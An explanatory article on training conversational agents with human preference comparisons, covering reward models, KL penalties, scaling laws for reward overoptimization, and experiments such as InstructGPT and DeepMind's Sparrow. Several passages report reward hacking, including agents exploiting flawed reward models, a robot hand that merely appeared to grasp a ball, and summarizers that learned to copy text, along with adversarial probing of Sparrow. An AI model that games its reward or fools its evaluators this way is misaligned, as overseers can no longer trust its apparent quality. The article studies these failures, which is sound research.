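# Learning from human preferences as a way to align conversational agents: amounts of feedback, crowdsourced datasets and reward models

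## How a conversational agent is trained from human comparisons

A conversational agent is a language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains such agents on people's judgements of their answers. Someone reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a single score. They then train the agent to produce answers that score highly. RLHF is now one of three methods that developers apply after a model's initial training, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). The other two are imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

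Researchers had trained simple agents on human ratings and rankings for years before Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled the approach up to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They taught a simulated robot to do backflips in less than an hour, from 900 comparisons of video clips a second or two long. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a language model, GPT-2, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons and trained models whose summaries of Reddit posts people preferred to the posters' own. OpenAI used the same method for InstructGPT in 2022 and, with slight changes to the data collection, for ChatGPT.

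### Why predicting text is not enough

Training starts from a base model, a network that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Such a model may continue a prompt instead of answering it. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reports an example from Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might well respond with requests to explain climate change and then the big bang to a six-year-old. This response is useless as an answer, but it is a reasonable prediction because the prompt could easily have come from a list of similar requests.

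The base model usually has the knowledge. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued correctly with George W. Bush, but then produced text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with RLHF and other later training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. The base model lacks a way to select, from everything it could write, what a person would want to read. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. An assistant should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

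Better imitation does not fully fix this. Stiennon and colleagues note that training a model to match human text does not penalize important errors, such as invented facts, more than trivial ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. It also rewards the model for reproducing the bad writing in its examples along with the good.

### Why comparisons and not a formula

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well the agent did. In chess the rules supply one, but nobody knows how to write a formula for the helpfulness of an answer. Christiano and colleagues describe the same problem for a robot that scrambles eggs. A simple formula captures the task only roughly, so the robot may score well without doing what people wanted.

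Formulas can be poor measures of summary quality. Researchers had long scored summaries with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a summary written by a person. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with human judges about 57% of the time on summaries from a model trained by imitation. On summaries from their better models, trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

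People can recognize a good answer even when they can't define or write one. There are practical reasons to ask them to compare answers rather than score each one out of ten. Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and in artificial tests that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. But *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, a survey of 95 papers by Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), cites earlier work in which numerical ratings were more useful than pairwise choices.

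### The pipeline

Developers first train the base model to answer prompts by having it imitate good answers that people have written to a range of prompts, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. These examples are expensive. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) add in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that for qualities like tone, politeness or safety there is often no single correct answer to write down.

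Next, the fine-tuned model produces several answers to each prompt, and an annotator, a person who compares or rates answers for a dataset, chooses among them. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public collection of such choices. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, since political positions change. The person preferred the second answer, but the record doesn't include the reason. They may have thought the name was right, welcomed the caution, or just found the longer answer more serious. Choices are also noisy. When the researchers in the Reddit project judged the same pairs of summaries, they agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

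The developers then train the reward model. They usually take a copy of the language model, remove the final layer, which predicts tokens, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number, the score r. To connect scores with choices they need an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It takes the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B to be

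P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half when the scores are equal. Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that a person picks A is 73%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, in which the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other.

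Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)),

averaged over the dataset. If the annotator did choose A, the loss in the example is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the annotator chose B, it is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. The surprising choice also pulls the two scores with more force, nearly three times as much, so the reward model changes most where its predictions were worst.

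The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 5.2 and 4.2 give the same 73%. A score therefore has no meaning by itself, and a poem with a score of 3 is not necessarily better than a medical answer with a score of 2. The formula also gives each answer a single hidden score for everybody, so 73% could describe a hundred people who all waver, or 73 who firmly want A and 27 who firmly want B. Finally, it implies that people almost never err when the gap between scores is large, which is false. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which would lower the prediction in the example to 71%.

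Reinforcement learning is the last step. The agent, which starts as the fine-tuned model, receives a prompt and writes an answer, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the agent's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model replaces human judges in this loop because people could not score so many answers by hand. Ziegler and colleagues ran 2 million rounds but needed only 5,000 human comparisons for their simplest tasks.

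The danger is that the agent finds answers that score well and are bad. The reward model has seen only a small sample of text, and its scores are unreliable far from that sample. Developers therefore subtract a penalty:

R = r(answer) − β log [π(answer) / π₀(answer)].

Here π is the probability the agent gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty on the difference. If an answer scores 1.2, has become ten times as probable, and β is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.23 and the reward is about 0.97. Averaged over the agent's answers, the log ratio is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the answers have moved from those of the starting model. The penalty keeps the agent's answers close to text that the reward model can score reliably, and it discourages the agent from giving the same answer to everything.

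If the penalty is too weak, the model can produce garbled text. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's account of the Reddit work, shows a summary that begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". This is called overoptimization, which means training so hard on the score that the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or gets worse.

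Developers can also repeat the cycle with new comparisons of the agent's latest answers. How much this helps depends on the task. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly. Ziegler and colleagues report that annotators preferred the summarization model trained with continuing feedback 71% of the time, but that the extra rounds made no clear difference for imitating a writing style.

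### Shortcuts around reinforcement learning

A reward model is useful even if no agent is trained on it. In best-of-N selection, the agent writes N answers (say 16) to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. This method is simple and convenient for testing a reward model, but the agent must generate N answers for every request. Developers can avoid this repeated computation by training the agent to imitate its own selected answers, which Lambert describes as the most basic RLHF technique.

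Direct preference optimization, a method from Rafailov and colleagues, trains the agent directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It makes preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less probable, relative to the starting model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption but replaces the score with β times the log ratio from the penalty above.

### Whose choices

What a reward model learns depends on where the comparisons come from, although the mathematics is the same for every source. The cheapest source is votes on forums such as Reddit and Stack Overflow. Users vote on posts for their own purposes, without being asked which of two answers is better, and researchers then turn the votes into comparisons. Kirk and colleagues describe these users as unknowing raters.

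Paid annotators make these comparisons. Nearly all the papers on large language models in the same survey used crowdworkers, hired through services such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI. Annotators follow instructions, so their choices partly reflect their employer's idea of a good answer. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) states that the preferences in InstructGPT are those of the annotators, the researchers who guided them and, less directly, the company's customers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) likewise decline to call the result alignment with "human values".

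Volunteers bring their own questions and follow no employer's guidelines. On Arena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two models without seeing the models' names. People using a live product may give feedback without meaning to, because developers can infer it from the mood or length of users' replies. Another AI model can also compare answers, using written principles that people supply. Human judgement then enters through those principles and through the model's own training.

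### Preference and value

A preference here means a choice between answers that someone makes on one occasion, with a particular display and a limited time to read, while a value is a standard the person would stand by on reflection. Someone who shows a business plan to a chatbot may pick the flattering reply over the critical one and still believe that an adviser ought to be candid. The distinction is not always sharp. Kirk and colleagues observe that common targets such as "helpful, honest and harmless" mix practical preferences with moral judgements.

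An early experiment shows how the answers people choose can differ from those they would defend with more time, even without flattery. Ziegler and colleagues asked annotators to choose the best summaries and told them to penalize inaccuracy, but not copying. The trained models became "smart copiers", as the researchers called them, which lifted whole sentences from the source. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and some annotators seem to have checked for it as a quick test of accuracy. The annotators preferred the copied summaries to ones written by people. The training worked in the sense that the models gave the annotators what they chose, but it is much less clear that the annotators, with more time, would have defended copying as the mark of a good summary.

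Whether choices can represent values is a philosophical dispute. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against treating preferences as basic, and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) lists the idea that preferences adequately represent values among the core assumptions of current practice. Training on comparisons cannot settle this dispute, because every step after the comparisons takes the choices as given.

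Three empirical questions remain. How many comparisons does it take to change an agent's behaviour, and when do more of them stop helping? How often does a reward model pick the same answer as a human judge, given that human judges often disagree with each other? And has a model that predicts people's choices well learned what they value, or only what they tend to click on?

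## Theory: how much a given number of comparisons can achieve

The number of comparisons used to train a reward model limits how hard developers can usefully train an agent on its scores. With fewer comparisons, the reward model makes more mistakes, and training pushes the agent towards answers that it wrongly scores highly. The harm from these mistakes therefore depends on both the number of comparisons and how far the agent moves from its starting model, measured by KL divergence.

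### How true reward rises and falls

Finding the point where quality starts to drop takes a great many judgements, because someone has to assess the agent's answers at every stage of optimization. Human judgements are too expensive for this, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model instead. Their "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by always choosing the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimized an agent's answers against each proxy by reinforcement learning or best-of-N selection. The gold score is the true reward by definition in this setup, so they could measure the true gain at any point.

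The proxy's score kept climbing. The gold score climbed too, slowed down and then fell. If d stands for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-N selection: gain = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b·log d).

The constant a sets the initial rate of improvement, and b sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that rate. In best-of-N selection, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b), where it is half what it would have been had the initial rate continued. Larger proxies had a smaller b and reached higher peaks. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula when they had results only for N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

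If the true rewards of the agent's possible answers to a prompt follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the KL divergence needed to raise the average reward grows with the square of the increase, which is where the square root comes from. Raising the average by one standard deviation requires at least half a nat of KL divergence (the nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Raising it by two requires at least 2 nats, and by three at least 4.5 nats. A KL divergence of K nats can therefore raise the average by at most σ√(2K). Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves an upper bound of this form for any reward whose extreme values are about as rare as a bell curve's. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the exact limit for other distributions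 as well. In their tests on summarization and safety, best-of-N selection came close to the limit, though it needed almost 10,000 answers per prompt at the largest KL divergences. PPO and direct preference optimization stayed well below the limit.

This explains why the true reward rises at first, but not why it later falls. Gao and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a proxy misleads. The first is noise. If a proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise of equal variance, about half of any gain in the score is a gain in true reward. Such noise slows progress but never reverses it. The second, which does cause a reversal, arises when the agent produces answers unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, the proxy may learn to reward length, and the agent then keeps lengthening its answers past the point where length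 helps.

Liu and colleagues point out that a high average accuracy does not prevent this, because the overrated answers may have been rare or absent in the data that developers used to check the reward model. A weak KL penalty makes the problem much worse. The best possible agent under the penalty multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If the reward model overrates an answer by 0.5, the mistake multiplies that answer's probability, before rescaling, by 2.7 when β is 0.5 and by 148 when β is 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the resulting loss of true reward depends on this exponential term.

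Even a strict KL limit guarantees good outcomes only under certain conditions. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that the limit is enough if the reward model's errors are independent and very large ones are extremely rare, but that it gives no such guarantee when the errors have heavy tails, so that a few answers are wildly overrated.

The same rise and fall occurs with human judges. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization agents against one reward model with penalties of different strengths and asked people to judge the results. Light optimization improved the summaries, but under heavier optimization people liked them less and less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. The problem also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement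 learning also fits direct preference optimization and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the true reward.

### What Gao and colleagues found about dataset size

More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but only above a threshold of about 2,000. Below that, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance. Larger models did not need many fewer comparisons to reach the threshold, although Gao and colleagues warn that some of OpenAI's other internal results contradicted this, so the finding may be specific to their set-up.

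They also checked whether small datasets fail only because training on them is short. Going through the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons, seen once each, improved it substantially, so the proxies had lacked information.

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for how a and b change with the number of comparisons. Their formulas therefore show how far to optimize against a given reward model, but not how many comparisons a given improvement requires.

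### A joint law for comparisons and KL divergence

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply a rule of this kind. The achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K}),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the most that the agent may diverge from its starting model. Whichever quantity is smaller sets the ceiling.

They derive it from a deliberately simple model. Every possible answer has a true reward, which nature draws independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of all answers relevant, so p expresses how much the answers to different prompts overlap. The developers choose M pairs without knowing anything about the rewards, and learn which answer in each pair is better. The starting model knows nothing about the rewards, so its answers are average. The full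 bound is

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

and each half has its own short argument.

The half with K would hold even if the developers knew every reward exactly. To do better than average, the agent has to shift probability from its usual answers to better ones, and KL divergence charges for the shift. A standard inequality from information theory gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

for every positive number t. The tightest version comes from t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the right-hand side σ√(2K), the same square root as before.

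The half of the bound that contains M holds even if there is no limit on how much the agent can change. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the expected reward of any other answer is only average. At best, the agent gives the highest-reward answer among the roughly 2pM that are relevant to the prompt. The highest of n draws from a bell curve is, on average, at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean. Replacing n with 2pM + 1, where the extra one accounts for the option of an average answer, gives the bound.

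The logarithm comes from this last step. The tallest of 10,000 people is taller than the tallest of 100, but not by much, because very tall people are rare. Similarly, the best answer in a larger dataset is only slightly better than the best answer in a smaller one.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a gain close to the upper bound is achievable. Their method compares every pair among about √(2M) answers, which yields a complete ranking, and then chooses the highest-ranked relevant answer that the KL budget allows. When M and K are large, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the bound. Noisy choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model leave the growth rate unchanged, because each answer appears in many comparisons and the errors average out. But the researchers designed this favourable arrangement, and ordinary preference datasets do not compare every answer with every other. The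 theorem doesn't guarantee that such datasets do as well.

### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues tested the law in a larger version of the earlier simulation. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each of 1,000 prompts from Arena, the public comparison website, they generated 600 answers and arranged them in 300 pairs for the gold model to label. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. To test each proxy, they used it for best-of-N selection on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, tried many values of N, and recorded the highest gold score it reached.

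These peaks rise nearly in a straight line with the square root of log M. This law accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation when the gold model's labels are free of noise. For the smallest proxy, it accounts for 99.2%, compared with 80% for a curve that grows with the square root of M and 57% for a line proportional to M. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the law still accounted for around 95% to 96% of the variation. This is good evidence that returns diminish steeply.

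The evidence for the exact formula is weaker. A curve that grows with log M, without the square root, reached 99.0% for the smallest proxy and fitted that proxy slightly better than the square-root curve when labels were noisy. Statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies when labels were free of noise. The two curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, so only much larger datasets would clearly distinguish them.

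The experiment also departs from the theory, which assumes that comparing two answers reveals nothing about a third. A real reward model generalizes, and this one had to, because nobody had compared any of the answers to the 128 test prompts. The results therefore support the shape of the curve, but they do not show that the bound is a strict ceiling for real systems. The rewards did not follow a perfect bell curve either. For the four prompts the researchers examined, the scores had a longer tail on the low side, but the law still fitted.

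Two features of the test make the results look better than they would be in practice. The researchers located each peak with the gold score, whereas a developer has to find it with a limited number of human judgements. They also used best-of-N selection and a mathematical stand-in for ideal reinforcement learning instead of training agents. The shortfall that Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured for PPO suggests that actual training would gain less.

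### What a hundred times more comparisons buys

Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons and is thinking of collecting a million. Let K be large enough not to matter, and set p to 1, so that every answer is relevant to every prompt. The logarithm in the bound, log(1 + 2pM), is close to log M for large datasets, and log M rises from 9.2 to 13.8, a factor of 1.5. The bound grows with the square root of the logarithm, so a hundred times the data raises it by about 22%, or 21% with the full expression. The maximum gain the bound allows with 10,000 comparisons is therefore more than four fifths of the maximum with a million.

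This result depends heavily on p, which Aouad and colleagues treat as a stylized quantity. If only one answer in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt, 10,000 comparisons involve about 20 relevant answers and a million involve about 2,000. In that case, the same increase in comparisons raises the ceiling by 58%. Extra comparisons help more when the existing ones have little relevance to the prompts users will send.

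The number of comparisons also determines a sensible KL budget, which is about the logarithm in the bound. A smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks overoptimization for no gain, because the bound stays flat. When p is one in a thousand, the budget is about 3 nats for 10,000 comparisons, roughly the divergence of picking the best of 55 answers. For a million comparisons it is about 7.6 nats, or the best of about 5,400.

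A developer with a small dataset can thus expect a good part of the available improvement, provided the optimization is light. Stopping early may be enough to keep it light. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as early stopping. But if their threshold of about 2,000 comparisons holds elsewhere, even a small dataset needs thousands of them. The bound describes the best possible use of the data, and a real reward model may learn almost nothing from a few hundred comparisons.

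Results with human judgements also show slow growth, although they measure accuracy and not the agent's gain. When Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons, each doubling of the data added only about 1.1% to accuracy. An older kind of theory seems more optimistic. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and finds that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times the data halves it. The two results are compatible because the error can keep shrinking at that rate while the gain levels off, since an agent that already picks good answers gains little from a more exact score.

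### Which comparisons to collect

Some comparisons are much more informative than others, which the law does not account for. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, trained reward models on pairs made up of the best of N answers and a random one of the others. Training on 2,048 of these pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 ordinary pairs. The best of 16 answers tends to be much better than a random one of the others, which makes the difference between good and bad easier to learn.

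The saving is smaller than it looks, because a reward model did the labelling in this experiment, and a person would first have to find the best of 16 answers. Pukdee and colleagues say this takes at most four comparisons, but four is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament of 16, which takes 15 comparisons. At that rate, the 2,048 pairs would require over 30,000 human judgements. The method saves labour only if people can pick out the best answer at a glance, as they might with images. In large datasets, comparisons involving the very best answers also leave the middle of the range poorly covered. In a synthetic test with 131,072 comparisons, ordinary pairs beat best-of-8 pairs by up to 10 percentage points.

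The variety of prompts matters too. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) describes reward models trained on up to 11,000 mathematics questions with 5 to 40 solutions each. For a training set of a given size, more questions with fewer solutions each consistently worked better than the reverse. This affects how to interpret the joint law, because Aouad and colleagues enlarged their dataset by increasing the number of prompts from two to a thousand, with 300 comparisons for each. Part of the growth that they attribute to the number of comparisons may therefore come from the greater variety of prompts.

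The theory assumes that developers choose all the pairs in advance, but they can also collect them in rounds as the agent changes. Fresh comparisons then correct the errors that the agent has begun to exploit. Gao and colleagues calculate from their formula for reinforcement learning that splitting the same total movement d into k rounds raises the final gold score by b·d·log k. They assume that a and b stay the same from round to round, but did not test this.

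### A model's score in place of human judgement

In both simulations the true reward is another model's score, which makes the experiments affordable but removes a source of failure. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up captures the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people actually want. They give the example of a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The people judging it chose the clips that looked right, and the reward model learned their choices correctly. Further comparisons from the same camera angle would only have confirmed the mistake. A formula in which M measures information about the true reward does not account for errors that every annotator shares.

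The theory also assumes, like the Bradley–Terry model, that everybody shares one hidden reward. If half the annotators prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, a larger dataset only gives a more precise estimate of the average of the two tastes. Liu and colleagues argue that developers must first decide whether to estimate an average preference, the preference of a particular group, or a separate one for each person. The number of comparisons they need depends on that choice, since a separate reward for each person has to be learned from the few comparisons that person makes.

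## Training experiments with small amounts of human feedback

Experiments with real people show that a modest amount of feedback can change a conversational agent a great deal, but it is harder to tell exactly what has changed. The agent may learn manners, such as a friendly tone, tidy formatting or a habit of hedging. It may learn obedience, which means doing what the user or a written rule asks. Or its values may change, at least as far as behaviour reveals them, so that it favours different things when no instruction settles the matter. These changes are easy to confuse, because an agent that gives respectful answers on request may have learned only to follow instructions.

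### Feedback from people in conversation

Several years before ChatGPT, researchers tried to improve chatbots with feedback from the people who talked to them. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a chatbot that asked for corrections. It chose its replies from 127,712 lines that people had written in earlier conversations. A classifier trained on 1,000 rated exchanges used the other person's words to estimate the probability that they were satisfied. When the estimate fell below one half, the bot said "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?", and the answer became a training example. Otherwise, the person's next remark became an example to imitate.

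In a sample of 200 corrections that people gave the bot, 53% were lines it could have used word for word, such as "my favorite food is pizza". Others were instructions, such as "answer the question about having children!" The researchers used all the corrections without cleaning them.

The test measured how often the bot picked, from 20 candidate replies, the one that a person had actually given. A bot trained on 20,000 examples of human conversation did this 30.3% of the time. Adding 60,000 corrections raised the figure to 37.8%, and then adding 60,000 remarks to imitate raised it to 39.7%. For a bot that started with 131,000 human examples, both kinds of feedback together added only 1.6 percentage points. On average, 20,000 corrections helped about as much as 60,000 remarks to imitate, probably because each correction addressed a mistake that the bot had made.

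The bot became better at polite small talk, but the improvement is hard to measure because the automatic test counts a sensible reply as wrong if it differs from the one the person gave.

Asking for corrections also interrupts the conversation. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, looked for signs of satisfaction that people give without being asked, such as laughter and cheerful language. They put more than 40 dialogue models online, with buttons for voting on each reply, and logged the conversations. After removing profanities and invalid entries, they had 45,179 exchanges. They then trained new bots on this fixed log so they could test each one before the public could teach it anything offensive. A KL penalty kept the bots close to a pretrained language model. Without it, a bot rewarded for asking questions did nothing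 else and made every sentence as long as it could.

The researchers calculated 30 possible cues and kept those that were stronger in replies with favourable votes. (The length of the conversation was not one of them.) They then trained a separate bot on each reward, and paid workers chatted with the bots and rated them on five seven-point scales. The totals, with 95% confidence intervals, include these:

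| What the bot's training rewarded | Total rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original model, without reinforcement learning) | 16.0 ± 1.9 |
| Avoiding repetition | 15.5 ± 2.0 |
| Users' votes | 14.5 ± 2.0 |
| Positive language from the user | 14.4 ± 2.3 |
| Laughter from the user | 14.3 ± 2.0 |
| Positive language from the bot | 12.1 ± 1.9 |

These figures don't support Jaques and colleagues' conclusion that implicit cues work better than votes. The bots trained on votes, laughter and positive language from users scored almost the same. The bot that avoided repetition did a little better, within the margin of error, but repetition is a property of the bot's own text, not a person's reaction. The votes also helped to select the cues. The researchers' explanation for why votes were a weak signal is more convincing. People rarely used the buttons, even though the instructions encouraged them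 to.

None of the trained bots scored higher than the original model. Those trained with the KL penalty drew more laughter and positive language from people, but the two in the main comparison of training methods scored only 11.3 and 12.2. They had learned to get the reaction that earned the reward, but people enjoyed the conversation less. The researchers suspect that the log was too small, so the bots relied on a narrow range of lines that people had responded well to before.

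### InstructGPT

Feedback had a much larger effect with a much stronger base model. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote many of the roughly 13,000 example answers that GPT-3 first learned to imitate, then ranked answers to 33,207 prompts. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, which make 6 to 36 pairs, so the reward model learned from roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. The 33,000 rankings are a fairer measure of what people contributed, because the pairs in one ranking overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues treated the pairs as separate training examples, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data.

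The annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, and still 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behaviour. InstructGPT also beat a version of GPT-3 trained only on the example answers, by about 73% to 27%, so training on comparisons added a good deal to imitation. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two large public collections of language tasks, most of them unlike customers' requests. On those requests, the resulting models won only 27% and 30% of the time against the imitation-trained model, which was trained on about 13,000 more relevant examples.

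The annotators agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, agreed with each other on 77.3% and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. The researchers also divided the annotators into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four. These models predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. InstructGPT had therefore learned more than the particular tastes of 40 people. But the second group came from the same hiring companies as the first, so its preferences are weak evidence of what other people would prefer.

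InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3 in most tests. On tasks such as summarization, where an answer should use only the text supplied, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead models to repeat falsehoods, InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size, even though people had preferred its answers to those of a much larger GPT-3 model.

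The results on toxic language show most clearly that InstructGPT had learned to obey the user rather than to value respect. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, was about equally toxic without that instruction, and was much more toxic when instructed to be. A model that valued respect should have been less toxic than GPT-3 even without the instruction, and should have resisted the instruction to be toxic. The labelling instructions help to explain this result. During training, annotators put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, and they reversed that order only for the final evaluation. On two tests of social stereotypes, InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3.

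InstructGPT also sometimes hedged when it should have answered directly. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there was no clear answer and offered several theories, one of which was that the sock helps the brain to leave its altered state. A careful expert would have said that nobody needs to eat socks. Ouyang and colleagues had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows, and they suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging in general.

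### Sparrow and its rules

Comparisons may mostly teach a model to please, so developers can ask people separately about what it must not do. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) did this with Sparrow, a 70-billion-parameter agent that could search the web. They wrote 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice" and "Do not make statements which are threatening".

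People gave two kinds of feedback on Sparrow, a conversational agent. In one task they chose the best of several replies, usually four. The researchers collected about 50,000 of these choices and reused another 23,000 from an earlier project. In the other task, known as adversarial probing, each participant received one rule, tried to lead the agent into breaking it, and then judged whether it had. The researchers collected 14,576 of these conversations, with between 284 and 4,302 ratings for each rule. One reward model predicted people's preferences, and another estimated the chance that a reply broke a given rule. Sparrow was trained on the sum of the two models' scores.

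When people tried to make Sparrow break a specific rule, it did so in 8% of conversations, far less often than the same base model with only a prompt. People also preferred its answers. When the researchers tested the two rewards separately, an agent trained only on preferences became much more popular but broke the rules more often. People's choices between replies did not reflect the rules and partly conflicted with them. One reason may be that many of the people choosing had never worked on the rules task and could pick a reply that broke a rule without realizing it.

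Narrow questions also made better use of people's time in some respects. Two people who judged the same conversation agreed more when asked about specific harms (0.53) than about harm in general (0.37), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Glaese and colleagues then trained two classifiers on about 380 conversations, one with the specific rules and one with a single label for harm. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that did not, the classifier trained with specific rules would rate the right one as riskier 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the other. With half the data, its figure was still 81%. It needed fewer conversations, but not necessarily fewer judgements, because people had rated every conversation against every rule.

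Training did not help with five of the rules, which covered stereotypes, insults, subtle slights against groups, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest this was because Sparrow found web pages to support bad answers, and because they had collected less data on distressing subjects to protect the annotators. A shortage of data can't be the whole explanation, because the rule on medical advice had 1,168 ratings, more than the rule on financial advice, which is not among the five.

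Social bias got worse in some tests. On a scale where 0 means balance and 1 means that every answer follows the stereotype, Sparrow's score rose from 0.06 to 0.10 on a test of how models link pronouns to occupations, and from 0.05 to 0.10 on questions whose correct answer was "I don't know". The second increase occurred largely because the trained agent admitted ignorance less often. Sparrow had a rule against stereotypes, but such a rule applies to one conversation at a time. An agent that hardly ever mentions women when asked about notable scientists may never break it, and no single annotator would notice the pattern. Sparrow learned to follow its rules, some more reliably than others, without learning the concern for fairness behind the rule on stereotypes.

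### Training with fewer comparisons

Collecting tens of thousands of judgements costs little compared with training a base model, but it takes a lot of human work, which methods from 2025 and 2026 try to reduce. ResponseRank matches the benchmark performance of ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs, so 7,000 comparisons could give the same performance as 10,000. This would reduce annotation costs but do much less to improve an agent, because returns grow so slowly with the number of comparisons that going from 7,000 to 10,000 raises the theoretical ceiling by only about 2%.

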